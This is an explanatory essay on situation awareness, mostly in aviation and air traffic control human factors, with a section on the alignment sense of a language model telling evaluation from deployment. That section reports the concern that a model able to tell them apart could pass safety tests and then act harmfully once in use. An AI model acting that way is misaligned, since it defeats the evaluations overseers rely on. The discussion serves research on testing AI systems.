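# Situational awareness: from aviation human factors to AI safety

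## Where the term came from and what the two fields mean by it

Situation awareness is an operator's current understanding of the surroundings that matter to the task. The term is used in human-factors engineering (also called ergonomics), which studies what people can perceive, remember and do, and designs equipment, tasks and training to suit. Since about 2022, researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, have used the similar term "situational awareness" for a language model's knowledge of what it is and of its own circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. *Taken out of context* (2023), an early experimental paper on the subject, defines a model as situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in testing or deployment.

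To illustrate the first sense, suppose a pilot is climbing towards cruising height while another aircraft descends through the same airspace. The traffic display shows the other aircraft, but the pilot is busy with a radio call, has not looked at the display, and believes the way ahead is clear. The pilot's situation awareness is wrong on a critical point. For the second sense, suppose a language model working as an assistant inside a company receives a message telling it to delete some server logs. The message may come from an administrator with a real server, or from an assessor who has invented the administrator, the server and the logs to see how the model responds. A model that cannot tell which is the case lacks part of what alignment researchers mean by situational awareness, even if it knows a lot about servers.

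Both fields use both "situation awareness" and "situational awareness", though "situational" is more common in aviation. Below, "situation awareness" refers to the human-factors sense and "situational awareness" to the alignment sense, except in titles and quotations.

### From pilots' talk to a research topic

Popular histories trace the idea to the First World War. According to HistoryNet, only about 5 percent of fighter pilots become aces, and situational awareness, the "Ace Factor", sets men like the German pilot Oswald Boelcke apart from the rest. This account applies a later name to an old skill and does not show that Boelcke's contemporaries used the term. Mike Spick's book *The Ace Factor*, whose subtitle ties air combat to situational awareness, dates only from 1988.

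Aircrew used the term loosely before researchers took it up. Eric Vogel, a US Air Force officer who had flown transport aircraft, described their usage in a laboratory report by Vidulich, Dominguez and colleagues (1994), *Situation Awareness*. Pilots speak of "keeping ahead of the airplane" from the first day of training. The Air Force's standard manual on instrument flying did not define situation awareness, though instrument flying depends on it, and Vogel supposed that flyers took a common understanding for granted. He gave the example of a young pilot with excellent hands and good technical knowledge who was approaching Los Angeles. Air traffic control cleared him for a published descent route, and he did not know where to find it. Vogel counted this as failing a basic test of situation awareness. The pilots' term included what a psychologist might have called poor preparation.

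Written definitions go back at least to the mid-1980s. Captain Cynthia Dominguez collected fifteen or so for the same report, and the earliest, from 1985, reads "awareness of conditions and threats in the immediate surroundings". Another, from 1986, describes envisioning where friendly and enemy forces are and where they soon will be. Several more papers came out in 1987 and 1988. In one of them, *A Theory of Situation Assessment*, Fracker wanted to know whether new display designs helped pilots keep track of a fast-changing battle. He argued that nobody could measure this without first having a theory of how pilots size up a situation. In another, Mica Endsley offered a measuring technique for the same purpose, so that designers could build cockpits that help the pilot survive combat. She was then an engineer at the aircraft maker Northrop, where she worked from 1986 to 1990, according to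 Purdue University's career profile *Mica R. Endsley*. Her 1988 definition, which became the most cited in the field, runs from perceiving the elements of a situation through comprehending them to projecting their near future.

The term then spread quickly. Stanton, Salmon and Walker's *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* used Google's count of words in English books and found almost no use of the term before the late 1980s and a steep climb afterwards. NATO's aerospace research body, AGARD, held a symposium in Copenhagen in October 1989 and published the proceedings as *Situational Awareness in Aerospace Operations*. On 17 July 1991 the head of the US Air Force, General Merrill McPeak, sent his staff a short memo asking what "situation awareness" meant. He wrote "I know it when I see it" and asked whether anyone could measure it objectively and whether pilots could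 learn it.

The laboratory team that had to answer him took its working definition from an Air Force working group, according to Vidulich and colleagues. That definition included the ability to "execute tasks" based on what the pilot perceives and forecasts. Endsley's does not include execution, so a pilot who understands everything and then flies badly has good situation awareness by her definition but poor situation awareness by the Air Force's.

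### Why automation made the concept urgent

The military's interest in situational awareness came from combat, while the airlines' came from cockpit automation. Adams and Pew described the airlines' problem in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (1990), written while they were working on a NASA project. A conventional airliner had up to 400 gauges and instruments. In the new "glass cockpits", half a dozen screens replaced most of them, and flight computers selected what to show and took over many of the crew's functions. Designers expected this to relieve the pilots, and it did reduce the manual work, but one pilot said of the old cockpits that "the workload was high but you were always aware of what's going on". The crew's job had moved from flying the aircraft towards overseeing the machines that flew it. Overseeing takes a discipline that hand-flying does not, because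 pilots who no longer feel the aircraft respond to their every movement have to decide to look and know what to look for.

More data on the screens does not solve this. Adams and Pew point out that a crew has several tasks running at once, information for those tasks arrives mixed together, and nothing consistently signals which of it is relevant. Whether a reading matters depends on what else is happening, so the pilot must already understand a good deal about the situation to recognize an important one. People can also think consciously about only one thing at a time, so keeping track of the situation is itself a task that competes with flying for attention.

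Adams and Pew give the example of a crash at Detroit. The crew had begun the pre-flight checklist properly, but a call from air traffic control interrupted them before they had verified the flaps, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. They then had to deal with confusion about the taxiway, a change of runway and late weather information, and they never went back to the checklist. The aircraft took off with its flaps up. Because the crew had been warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, they took the aircraft's sluggish behaviour for windshear and responded accordingly. Adams and Pew add that the aircraft could still have become airborne with proper handling. The case illustrates the effects of interruption more than those of automation, but it shows how a single missed item can lead a competent crew to a coherent but mistaken picture of their situation.

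Researchers distinguish between a mental model and a situation model. A mental model is a person's lasting general understanding of how a system works, for instance that an autopilot climbs to the selected altitude and then levels off. A situation model is that understanding filled in with current values, such as that the plane is passing 8,000 feet, 10,000 is selected, and the autopilot is about to level off. Automation can leave a pilot with an incomplete mental model or a wrong situation model. The pilot may never have learned what the autopilot does in a rarely used mode, or may know this but not have noticed that the mode has changed.

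Sometimes the designer is at fault. Charles Billings, a physician and aviation researcher, wrote about "automation opacity" in his commentary for Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the proceedings of a November 1995 conference in Florida. He observed that operators lack information because a designer did not expect them to need it, or withheld it to stop them "mucking about" with the system. He held that people who are to keep command of a system must be informed of its operation and involved in it.

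Accident figures strengthened the case for taking situation awareness seriously. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley cites a review of 175 military aviation mishaps in which situation awareness was the leading causal factor. She also cites her own review of major airline accidents between 1989 and 1992, which found it was a major factor in 88 percent of the accidents associated with human error. In both reviews, the analysts inferred the crew's awareness afterwards from what the crew had done.

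### The spread beyond aviation, and the 1995 special issue

All of these difficulties also arise outside aircraft. *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (Uhlarik and Comerford, 2002) lists what other fields that adopted the concept share with flying: changing conditions, large amounts of information, heavy mental load, long training, badly structured problems and little time. By the time of the Florida conference, which drew about 200 people from 12 countries, researchers were presenting work on air traffic controllers, anaesthetists, car drivers and nuclear power station control rooms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was among the sponsors.

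The concept still lacked an agreed meaning. Situation awareness is what psychologists call a construct, a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer. Mental workload is another, and Richard Pew, who co-wrote the cockpit paper, thought that situation awareness had replaced workload as "the buzzword of the '90s". In the ergonomics newsletter *Gateway* (Pew, Klein and colleagues, 1994), he noted that many analysts already treated situation awareness as a design criterion, and he doubted whether this was justified. He wanted someone to show first that it differed from good performance. One way would be to show that tests of the abilities thought to underlie awareness predict how well people do a practical task, while tests of other abilities, just as useful in general, do not. He also saw that the word "situation" needs limits. Unless the things to be aware of change with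 the situation, an operator has to be aware of everything all the time, and the concept is of little use.

In March 1995 the journal *Human Factors* published a special issue on situation awareness that contained many of the positions researchers still argue over. Its articles, listed in dblp's *Human Factors, Volume 37*, include Endsley's theory and her paper on measurement, an article by Adams, Tenney and Pew on managing complex systems, and Smith and Hancock's account of awareness as "adaptive, externally directed consciousness". The issue also includes studies of anaesthesia and of teams, and a warning by John Flach titled "Proceed with Caution". Uhlarik and Comerford report that the nine articles define situation awareness in nine different ways. Two of the nine are Endsley's, so that count may be slightly too high. Still, the field had produced well over 200 publications without agreeing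 on a definition. Dominguez had remarked the year before that this lack of agreement had characterized situation awareness from the start.

### Language models, and a second use of the term

The alignment sense requires some background on language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and estimates which word or piece of a word comes next. It writes whole answers by adding one piece after another. Developers set most of the adjustable numbers in pretraining, in which the network is trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of books, web pages and computer code. Some of that text is about language models, including how companies build and test them, so a model can pick up facts about language models before anyone asks it a question.

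The next step is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples or on ratings of the model's answers. It turns a general text predictor into an assistant with a name, a manner and rules about what to refuse. After that, the numbers usually stay fixed. In a conversation, the model has only what it learned in training and the text it is given, called the prompt. As it processes the prompt, the network computes long lists of intermediate values, called activations. Researchers with access to the model can record all of them, but nobody can make a comparable recording of a pilot.

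Evaluation means testing a model under the control of its developer or an outside assessor, and deployment means using it for real tasks. The two can look identical to the model, since both arrive as a prompt. Assessors often try to make them look identical because, as *Taken out of context* warns, a model that could tell the difference might score well on safety tests and then take harmful actions once in use. Alignment researchers therefore often see danger in a model having too much situational awareness, which is almost the opposite of the concern in human factors, where cockpit designers want pilots to have as much situation awareness as possible and worry about lapses in it.

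The two fields define the term differently. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, requires a situationally aware model to know its identity and facts about itself, draw inferences about its situation, and act on this knowledge. The first requirement hardly comes up in aviation, where pilots are assumed to know who they are. But the survey's list of tests for situational awareness includes one that grades models on perception, comprehension and projection, which is Endsley's scheme. Another review, *AI Awareness* (2025), treats that sequence as the classical account of an inner process and says that studies of language models assess its outcomes, such as whether the model can tell training, evaluation and deployment apart.

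Alignment researchers may have borrowed a theory made for pilots, or the two fields may only share an everyday phrase because both needed a term for knowing what is going on. If the theory was borrowed, it already covers language models and researchers only have to apply it. Three decades of work on how to measure situation awareness, and of disputes over whether it explains anything, then bear directly on how to test a model. Otherwise, assessors can't apply a finding about pilots to a model until someone has shown separately that it holds there.

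## Endsley's account: awareness as knowledge in the operator's head

Most other positions in human factors either build on Mica Endsley's account or argue against it. In 1988, she defined situation awareness as a person's perception of "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", along with "the comprehension of their meaning" and "the projection of their status in the near future". She built a theory around this definition in 1995 and reviewed the theory and its critics in *Theoretical Underpinnings of Situation Awareness* (2000).

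The "elements" are whatever matters for the job. For a pilot they include other aircraft, terrain, weather and the state of the aircraft's systems. For an anaesthetist they include the patient's blood pressure and intravenous drugs. The "volume of time and space" covers only what is close enough, or will affect operators soon enough, to matter, and they restrict their attention to that. A thunderstorm 300 miles ahead is inside the volume for an airliner that will reach it in 40 minutes, but outside it for a helicopter circling the airfield.

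Everything in the definition is something a person knows. Screens, radios and colleagues supply that knowledge, but on this account they have no awareness themselves.

### The three levels, with two aircraft at one altitude

Suppose an air traffic controller has two airliners on the radar screen, both at 35,000 feet, flying straight towards each other and 40 nautical miles apart. Each has a ground speed of 450 knots, so the gap closes at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. The controller must keep aircraft at the same altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart. The gap will shrink by 35 miles, to that minimum, in 2 minutes 20 seconds. If nobody acts, the aircraft meet 20 seconds later.

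At level 1, perception, the controller has taken in the separate facts about the two aircraft: their symbols, call signs, altitudes, speeds and directions of flight. Some facts may come from other sources, such as a pilot's radio report of turbulence. A person with only level 1 awareness could read every number aloud correctly without realizing that anything was wrong.

Level 2 is comprehension, in which the controller combines the facts and judges what they mean for the goals of the job. Equal altitudes and opposite directions mean that these two flights are in conflict, and that the conflict matters more than anything else on the screen. To recognize this, the controller needs knowledge that the screen does not show, including the separation rule and the fact that neither flight has permission to climb, descend or turn in the next few minutes. A trainee who has read the same numbers may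 not recognize the conflict.

Level 3 is projection. The controller knows that separation will be lost in 2 minutes 20 seconds, and that if a radio call to a third aircraft takes 40 seconds, the two airliners will be 30 miles apart when it ends, with 1 minute 40 seconds left. Endsley counts time among the things an operator has to be aware of, both how long remains before an event and how quickly the situation is changing. A controller who has projected this far can ask for a gentle turn now and avoid needing a sharp one later.

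Each level depends on the ones below it, since an operator can't understand or project a fact they don't have. But Endsley has argued against critics who read the levels as a fixed sequence, saying that operators don't always work through them in order. They can also use a higher level to fill in a lower one. For example, a controller who understands the traffic can guess an altitude that has disappeared from the screen.

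The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is not entirely clear, because describing two aircraft as "in conflict" already involves a prediction about where they are going. The difference is easiest to see when someone understands the present but gets the future wrong. For example, the controller might recognise the conflict but work from the planned speeds, unaware that a strong tailwind is carrying one aircraft over the ground at 550 knots. The gap would then be closing at 1,000 knots, and the aircraft would lose separation after 2 minutes 6 seconds, 14 seconds sooner than the controller expects.

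### How the operator builds the picture

Endsley's theory is about how an operator, such as the controller, manages to acquire this knowledge in the time available. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) names limited attention and limited working memory as the critical obstacles. An operator's tasks compete for attention, and working memory is a small short-term store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment.

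Researchers at NASA reviewed accidents that investigators had attributed to crew error and concluded that nearly half involved interruption, distraction, or preoccupation with one task while neglecting another. In one example, the crew of a DC-9 airliner, struggling with an unsteady approach to the runway, had not switched the hydraulic pumps to high, so the landing gear did not come down. They did not notice and landed without it.

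An operator uses working memory to hold new readings, combine them with older ones, work out what they mean, project them forward and choose a response. These tasks all compete for the same limited capacity. This is manageable with two aircraft on the screen, but twenty aircraft make 190 possible pairs, and no controller can check them all for conflicts before two of the aircraft meet.

Endsley explains that experienced controllers can handle twenty aircraft because they draw on long-term memory, which is not as tightly limited as working memory. They use mental models of traffic and aircraft to judge which readings to look at, how to combine them, and how a situation of this type usually develops. They also match the scene in front of them against typical situations they remember, which psychologists call schemata (singular schema). For example, a controller recognises two symbols with the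 same altitude pointing at each other as a familiar pattern, without doing any subtraction. If the pattern comes with a standard remedy, the controller can respond almost at once. A novice knows few such patterns and has to work things out step by step, so the same screen can overload a novice and leave an experienced controller with time to spare.

Operators also use mental models to fill gaps in their information. A controller who knows an aircraft's type can assume its usual rate of climb and will normally be right, but in an unusual case the same shortcut produces an error. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, describe a patient in severe pain who was receiving ketamine through a syringe pump. When changing the syringe, a nurse apparently prepared the usual strength for sedation, 50 milligrams per millilitre, although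 the order, which was available throughout, was for 1 milligram per millilitre. Staff found the mistake at the change of shift.

Endsley proposes these ways around the limits as hypotheses, and some have better support than others. To study attention, Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, questioned 20 active controllers about the traffic while they watched re-creations of 14 real incidents in which controllers had let aircraft come too close together. In a 2000 review, Endsley cites this work to support the claim that busy controllers shed less important information first and protect what they need to keep aircraft apart. But the participants were only watching, and controllers who are issuing instructions may well spread their attention differently.

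#### Expectations, and what happens when they are wrong

A good mental model or briefing leads a person to expect certain things. These expectations speed up perception, because the person knows where to look and what to look for, but they also bias it. A controller who has just told a pilot to climb to 33,000 feet expects to hear "33,000" in reply, and may hear it even when the pilot says something else.

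Debra Jones studied a version of this problem called the "representational error", in which an operator perceives all the relevant information correctly but misreads its significance because their picture of the situation is wrong. In *Reducing Situation Awareness Errors in Air Traffic Control*, Jones (1997) gave controllers a piece of false information during a highly realistic simulation and then supplied cues that contradicted it. Only 35 percent of these cues led controllers to notice that their picture was wrong.

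Some cues were bizarre, meaning that they made no sense if the controller's picture was correct, and others were merely irrelevant to that picture. The bizarre cues had more effect, as Jones had predicted. She found no difference between unexpected events and the absence of expected ones, although she had predicted that unexpected events would have more effect. If a controller wrongly thinks that a flight is about to land nearby, for instance, seeing it climb is an unexpected event, while seeing it fail to descend is the absence of an expected one. Jones and Endsley (2000), in *Overcoming representational errors in complex environments*, report the same pattern and suggest that designers should emphasise the kinds of information that operators are naturally less inclined to respond to.

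This result supports Endsley's theory. If expectations guide perception, a wrong expectation should be hard to dislodge, and it was. This is a problem for operators, because the expectations that normally save a controller effort also make a wrong picture of the situation persist. Putting more information on the screen is then a weak remedy, because the operator will interpret much of it to fit that picture.

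#### Goals

In Endsley's account, an operator usually has several goals, and the one active at the moment determines which mental model the operator uses. The goal and the model together then direct the operator's attention and determine how the operator interprets incoming information.

While the controller's goal is to keep aircraft apart, altitude and closing speed are relevant but fuel on board is not. Suppose one of the two pilots then reports an engine failure. Landing that aircraft becomes the pressing goal. Although the screen has hardly changed, the controller now needs to know the nearest suitable airfield, the wind there and how much fuel is left.

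Psychologists call this top-down or goal-driven processing. An operator who worked only in this way would never find out that the goal ought to change, so Endsley pairs it with bottom-up or data-driven processing, in which something conspicuous, such as an alarm, a flashing symbol or strain in a pilot's voice, catches the attention of an operator who was not looking for it. If it shows that another goal has become more urgent, the operator switches to that goal. Good operators alternate between the two kinds of processing constantly. The DC-9 crew can serve as an example of this alternation failing. They were working hard on a sensible goal, steadying the approach, and nothing drew their attention away from it in time.

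The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes a similar loop in air traffic control, in which perception provides the basis for situation awareness, and awareness can guide attention and so influence what the controller perceives next. An early mistake can therefore persist, because a controller who wrongly believes that a pair of aircraft is safe has less reason to look at them again.

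### Awareness, the process behind it, and the decision after it

Endsley uses "situation awareness" for a state of knowledge and "situation assessment" for the process of reaching it. A controller assesses the situation by scanning the screen, listening to the radio and recognising a pattern, and the resulting knowledge that the two airliners will lose separation in 2 minutes 20 seconds is awareness. Two controllers can reach that knowledge differently, one through recognition and the other through arithmetic, and have the same awareness of the conflict at that moment. One of them, however, has probably had to neglect more of the other traffic to do so.

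Separating the state of knowledge from the process of acquiring it lets researchers compare what an operator knows at a given moment with the facts. Endsley's measuring technique does this by stopping a simulation and questioning the operator. But the distinction leaves out how the state and the process affect each other in practice, since what a person knows now shapes what they look for next.

She also separates awareness from the decision, and the decision from its execution. Slides that her company SA Technologies presented in February 2000 show awareness, decision and performance of actions as successive stages, affected by ability, experience, training and workload. An operator can go wrong at any stage. The controller may understand the conflict perfectly but choose a turn that sends one airliner towards a third aircraft, or choose the right turn but give it to the wrong call sign.

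Luck can also help a controller who has missed the conflict altogether, for example if one of the pilots happens to ask for a lower altitude. Endsley therefore treats the link between awareness and performance as probabilistic, meaning that good awareness makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

In Endsley's study of human error in aircraft accidents, 26.6 percent of the cases involved a crew that made a poor decision despite appearing to have adequate awareness for making it. There could be no such cases if "situation awareness" were only another name for performing well, and Richard Pew had asked for just this kind of evidence that the two differ. The evidence is limited, though, because here too analysts inferred the crew's awareness afterwards. They were able to apply the distinction, but there was no independent check that they applied it correctly.

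### The evidence from error reports

Endsley's 1995 article also sorts errors by the level at which awareness failed. Jones and Endsley applied this taxonomy to aviation in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996). They used reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, controllers and others voluntarily report incidents and near misses. They searched the reports for the term "situational awareness" and assigned each error they found to a level.

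Of the pilots' errors, 76 percent were at level 1, about 20 percent at level 2, and only a few percent at level 3, projection. In 35 percent of all the errors, or nearly half of those at level 1, the information was available but the pilot did not attend to it. The remaining level 1 errors had causes that included missing data, data that was hard to detect, misreading and forgetting.

Taken at face value, this means that pilots go wrong mostly because they lack the facts, and much less often because they misunderstand them. This fits the theory's emphasis on attention, and it implies that designers should focus on what a busy crew will actually see.

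Schulz and colleagues later applied the same taxonomy to 200 consecutive eligible reports from a German reporting system for critical incidents in anaesthesia and intensive care. They found a situation awareness error in 163 of them. The table gives each level's share of those 163 errors so that the results can be compared with the aviation figures.

| Level of the error | Kinds of error in the taxonomy | Pilots' reports, 1996 | Anaesthesia reports, 2016 |
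|---|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | Data missing, hard to detect, not monitored, misperceived or forgotten | 76% | 47% |
| 2, comprehension | Mental model missing, incomplete or wrong; too much reliance on default values | about 20% | 39% |
| 3, projection | Mental model missing or incomplete; current trend carried too far forward | the remaining few percent | 15% |

Perception is the largest category in both columns, but by a much smaller margin in the hospital. Medicine may really be different, since a patient's condition takes more interpreting than an altimeter reading. There are also several reasons to think the difference may come from the coding.

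Coders often disagree about the level. In the German study, two experts read each report separately. They agreed on whether there was an awareness error in 90 percent of cases, but on its level in only 66.9 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48 for the level. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 36 percent agreement, and that the experts got roughly halfway from there to full agreement. They settled the remaining cases by rereading the reports and discussing them.

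One of their cases shows why this is hard. An anaesthetist took over a patient in the middle of an operation after what he called a detailed handover. When he replaced an empty infusion bag, the new infusion flushed concentrated adrenaline from the tubing into the patient, whose systolic blood pressure jumped to 250. Schulz and colleagues could not tell from the report whether nobody had told him about the adrenaline or he had been told and forgotten. These are separate entries in the taxonomy and call for different remedies. The system's staff also remove details they consider unimportant before publishing a report.

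The coding rules also affect the totals. When a report contained linked errors at several levels, the German coders recorded only the most basic one. For example, if staff failed to connect the blood oxygen monitor and then did not realise that the patient was short of oxygen, the coders counted a single error of perception. This rule is reasonable for finding where the trouble began, but it shifts the totals towards level 1, because most people who miss a fact also fail to understand and project it.

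The selection of cases also limits what the study can show. People file reports when something has gone wrong, or nearly has, and Jones and Endsley searched those for reports that already used the term they were studying. Their sample cannot show how often pilots overlook the same kinds of information on flights that end without trouble. If pilots overlook it just as often on those flights, the lapse does not distinguish bad flights from good ones. For the same reason, a high count of awareness errors among incidents does not measure how much danger poor awareness adds.

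Analysts still use the method. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Situationally Unaware*, researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration coded 155 reports on helicopter air ambulances, 102 from the voluntary system and 53 from accident investigators, and cited situational awareness more often than any other human factor. That study, dated November 2024, also lacks a matching set of uneventful flights.

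Hindsight adds a further difficulty, because an analyst who knows the outcome always risks holding the crew to an ideal standard. Charles Billings, in his commentary for Garland and Endsley, used Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness would match the real situation perfectly. Attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could manage with the information available at the time, and actual awareness is what the fallible operator has.

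The taxonomy does not protect against this, because it lists "data was not available" among the errors of perception. Under it, someone who could not have known a fact has still made a situation awareness error. Billings divides the cases more usefully. When expert operators regularly have less awareness than is attainable, he looks for the fault in training or in how the system presents information. When even the attainable awareness is less than they need, the cause may be a situation that nobody understands well enough to describe, but the more common cause is the automation opacity that he traced to designers.

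The reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to design against, such as a drug name in small print on a syringe pump or two look-alike infusion bottles. They are useful for generating remedies and suggesting what to study, but they are poor evidence of how common a failure is or what caused it, and they cannot establish what was in the operator's mind. Jones's simulation is much narrower, but it is better evidence of what the operator was thinking. She planted the false information herself, so she knew what was true and when each contradicting cue appeared, without having to reconstruct this from a bad outcome.

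### What the account commits its holders to

Endsley's account defines awareness relative to the goals of a job. The controller and the two pilots are concerned with the same piece of sky, but each needs to know different facts about it. To assess awareness, a researcher must therefore first work out what a particular job requires a person to know, usually by asking experienced people about their goals and the decisions those goals involve. This partly answers Pew's complaint that the word "situation" needs limits. It also assumes that the job has settled goals and that experts can say beforehand what will matter, which is least likely to be true in the unusual cases that worry safety engineers most.

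In Endsley's account, only a human operator can have situation awareness. If the altitude is on the screen but the controller has not looked, nobody is aware of it, however accurate the display. Endsley extends the idea to teams, but a team's awareness still depends on how far each member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require, so the analyst assesses it person by person. The theory explains awareness through human attention, working memory, schemata and expectations, and explains failures by the limits of those faculties.

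Finally, more awareness is always better on this account, because only knowledge that the job requires counts as awareness. Useless data cannot add to it, and a flood of data that crowds out an important reading reduces it. Because attention is limited, an operator may have to give up awareness of one thing to gain awareness of another, but would still be better off with both. On the scale that Billings describes, actual awareness can at most match the ideal. The account also assumes that the operator wants to achieve the job's purpose, so a controller who understands the traffic better will use that understanding to keep the aircraft apart.

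## Accounts that place awareness in the interaction or in the whole system

Two rival accounts define awareness more broadly than Endsley does. In the perceptual-cycle account, awareness arises in a person's ongoing interaction with their surroundings, so action is part of it. In the distributed account, awareness belongs to a whole system of people and devices, and no single member needs to have all of it.

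### The perceptual cycle

The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1976 that perception is a cycle. What people already know shapes what they expect, where they look and what they do, and what they find then changes what they know. In *Situation Awareness is Adaptive, Externally-directed Consciousness*, Smith and Hancock (1995) applied this idea to operators. They wanted to end a dispute over whether situation awareness is knowledge or the process of getting it. They thought the dispute had more to do with general views about how to study behaviour than with awareness itself.

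In the earlier example, a controller has two airliners 40 miles apart and flying towards each other. The controller knows how such conflicts usually go, checks that the sky to one side is clear, and tells one pilot to turn 20 degrees. If the turn took effect at once, the two aircraft would pass nearly 7 miles apart, but the pilot is slow to respond. When the turning aircraft settles on its new heading half a minute later, the radar shows that the two will pass only about 5.6 miles apart, barely more than the required 5. The controller now knows that this crew is slow, asks for another 10 degrees, and gives the crew's next instruction earlier.

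In one trip round the cycle, the controller's instruction changed the traffic and also worked as a test, because the response showed the controller something that the screen had not. Smith and Hancock describe activity that "samples and perhaps anticipates or alters the environment", which then informs the person again. In their view, awareness is in neither the head nor the world alone. Stanton and colleagues add in their review that good awareness should help people create better situations to be aware of. A test that compares a controller's knowledge with the facts at one moment does not measure this. Two controllers may answer its questions equally well even if one has arranged the traffic so that it is easy to follow and the other has let it become tangled.

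"Consciousness" alone would be too broad, since a controller can be conscious of a song. Smith and Hancock therefore require awareness to serve a goal that the task sets from outside. What the operator has to know and do then depends on relations among things in the environment, which they represent as a "risk space". They work this out for airliners, but the controller's problem is a simpler example. The time left before two aircraft on a head-on course lose separation is their distance apart minus 5 miles, all divided by their closing speed. The two airliners had 2 minutes 20 seconds. A second pair only 20 miles apart, closing at 5 miles a minute, would have 3 minutes. The second pair is less urgent despite being closer together, and a controller who understands this relation can see that even with a pair of speeds they have never met before.

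Adams, Tenney and Pew also drew on Neisser in their 1995 article, combining his cycle with an account of working memory. In a 1990 paper, Adams and Pew had already borrowed from research on reading the idea that active memory has two parts. A small part holds the few things a person is working on now, and a larger one holds the rest of the current situation. A pilot following the glideslope, the radio signal that marks the correct descent path, will notice a change in it at once. The same pilot will notice an odd engine noise fairly quickly, but just before touchdown will struggle to take in a radio call about something else. Memory thus provides a mechanism for the cycle, because what people are doing now affects what they can notice next.

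Adams and Pew nevertheless insisted that awareness "belongs to people and not the environment". Researchers can accept that knowing and acting depend on each other and still place awareness in the head.

Endsley's reply to her critics, *Situation awareness: misconceptions and misunderstandings* (2015), relies on much the same point and argues that their criticisms rest on misreadings of her model. Her 1995 article already describes people as operating "in a closed-loop manner", so that their actions change the environment they go on to perceive. The drawings also support her argument. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a version of her diagram that Lundberg redrew as a circle in 2015. It looks very similar to the perceptual cycle, with "situation awareness" in place of the mental model.

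The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether "awareness" should name one stage of the cycle or the whole cycle. It would be hard to settle by experiment. For example, both accounts would predict Jones's finding that controllers overlooked most of the cues contradicting a false picture. The cycle is the more useful description when operators largely create their own situations, as controllers do, unlike people watching a recording.

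### Awareness as something a system has

The distributed account is a more radical departure. It builds on the work of Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied how thinking is shared among groups of people and their instruments. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) defines situation awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". Knowledge is activated when a task requires it, and a person or a device may hold it.

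Their example is a firefighter who carries a gas analyser into a building. The analyser measures the level of toxic gas, compares it with a threshold and displays a warning. The firefighter reads the warning, decides to leave and pauses in the doorway. The incident commander sees the pause, concludes that something is wrong and orders the crew back to their vehicles. The commander has made the right decision without seeing the reading or being told anything.

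The case for treating this as one system is that studying any single member would not explain why it worked. The commander needs knowledge that fits with the firefighter's, but it need not be the same. Stanton and colleagues call such knowledge compatible, and argue that trying to give everyone the same picture could confuse people who have different jobs. Members can also make up for each other's limits, as when the analyser detects a gas that the firefighter cannot smell. Later papers call each exchange a "transaction" because the receiver uses the information for a new purpose. For example, two pilots may use the same airspeed, one to fly the aircraft and the other to check the flying.

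The contrast with Endsley's account of teams is smaller than it can appear. She holds that team members need the same awareness only where their jobs require the same information, so her account allows for a commander who doesn't know the gas reading.

#### How researchers map it

To study a system in this way, researchers list the pieces of information that a task involves and work out which are in use at each stage. Stanton and colleagues tried this in simulators of a Royal Navy frigate's operations room. An observer sat behind an officer, plugged into the console and recorded radio traffic, conversation, hand gestures and written notes. The researchers also interviewed an expert about the decisions made in fighting off an attack, and reduced the answers to key terms. For example, a remark that the plan depends on the threat, the available intelligence and the climate became "threat", "intelligence"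 and "weather". They then linked the terms with relations such as "has", "knows" and "causes".

The result was a network of 64 items covering attacks from the air, on the surface and from under water. The researchers treated the twelve items with five or more links to others as central, then marked which were active in each of seven phases of the operation. The enemy's "intent" was active in five phases, for example, but "intelligence" only in planning. A companion study of an airborne warning aircraft, *Distributed situation awareness in an Airborne Warning and Control System* (2008), found that both the content of awareness and its distribution among people and equipment changed from one phase of an air battle to the next.

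The frigate network's makers acknowledge as a limitation that it represents the "ideal" collection of knowledge for a mission and makes no reference to particular jobs. It therefore maps the knowledge needed aboard the ship at each stage. To learn whether anybody aboard had that knowledge, a researcher has to add evidence about who had access to what, and when.

### Air France 447

The best-known application of the method is to the Air France flight 447 accident. The aircraft left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic early the next morning, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in charge as the aircraft entered a band of severe weather near the equator. Ice blocked the pitot tubes, the forward-facing sensors used to measure airspeed. The autopilot received unusable airspeed readings and disconnected.

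The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up into a steep climb. The aircraft lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A stall warning sounded 75 times. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, and neither co-pilot could tell him what was happening. Just 49 seconds before the recording ended, the pilot flying first mentioned that he had been holding the stick back the whole time.

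The French investigators concluded that the crew had not connected the loss of airspeed with the right procedure and had not recognised the stall. In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016) used the investigators' report and the cockpit transcript to examine which information was present in the whole system, which was missing, and which exchange should have supplied it. They found that several parts of the system lacked different pieces of information.

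| Part of the system | What it lacked | What went wrong in the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and cockpit computers | A valid airspeed | The frozen pitot tubes sent false values |
| Central warning display | The speed problem and the procedure for it | It showed a run of confusing messages and no relevant procedure |
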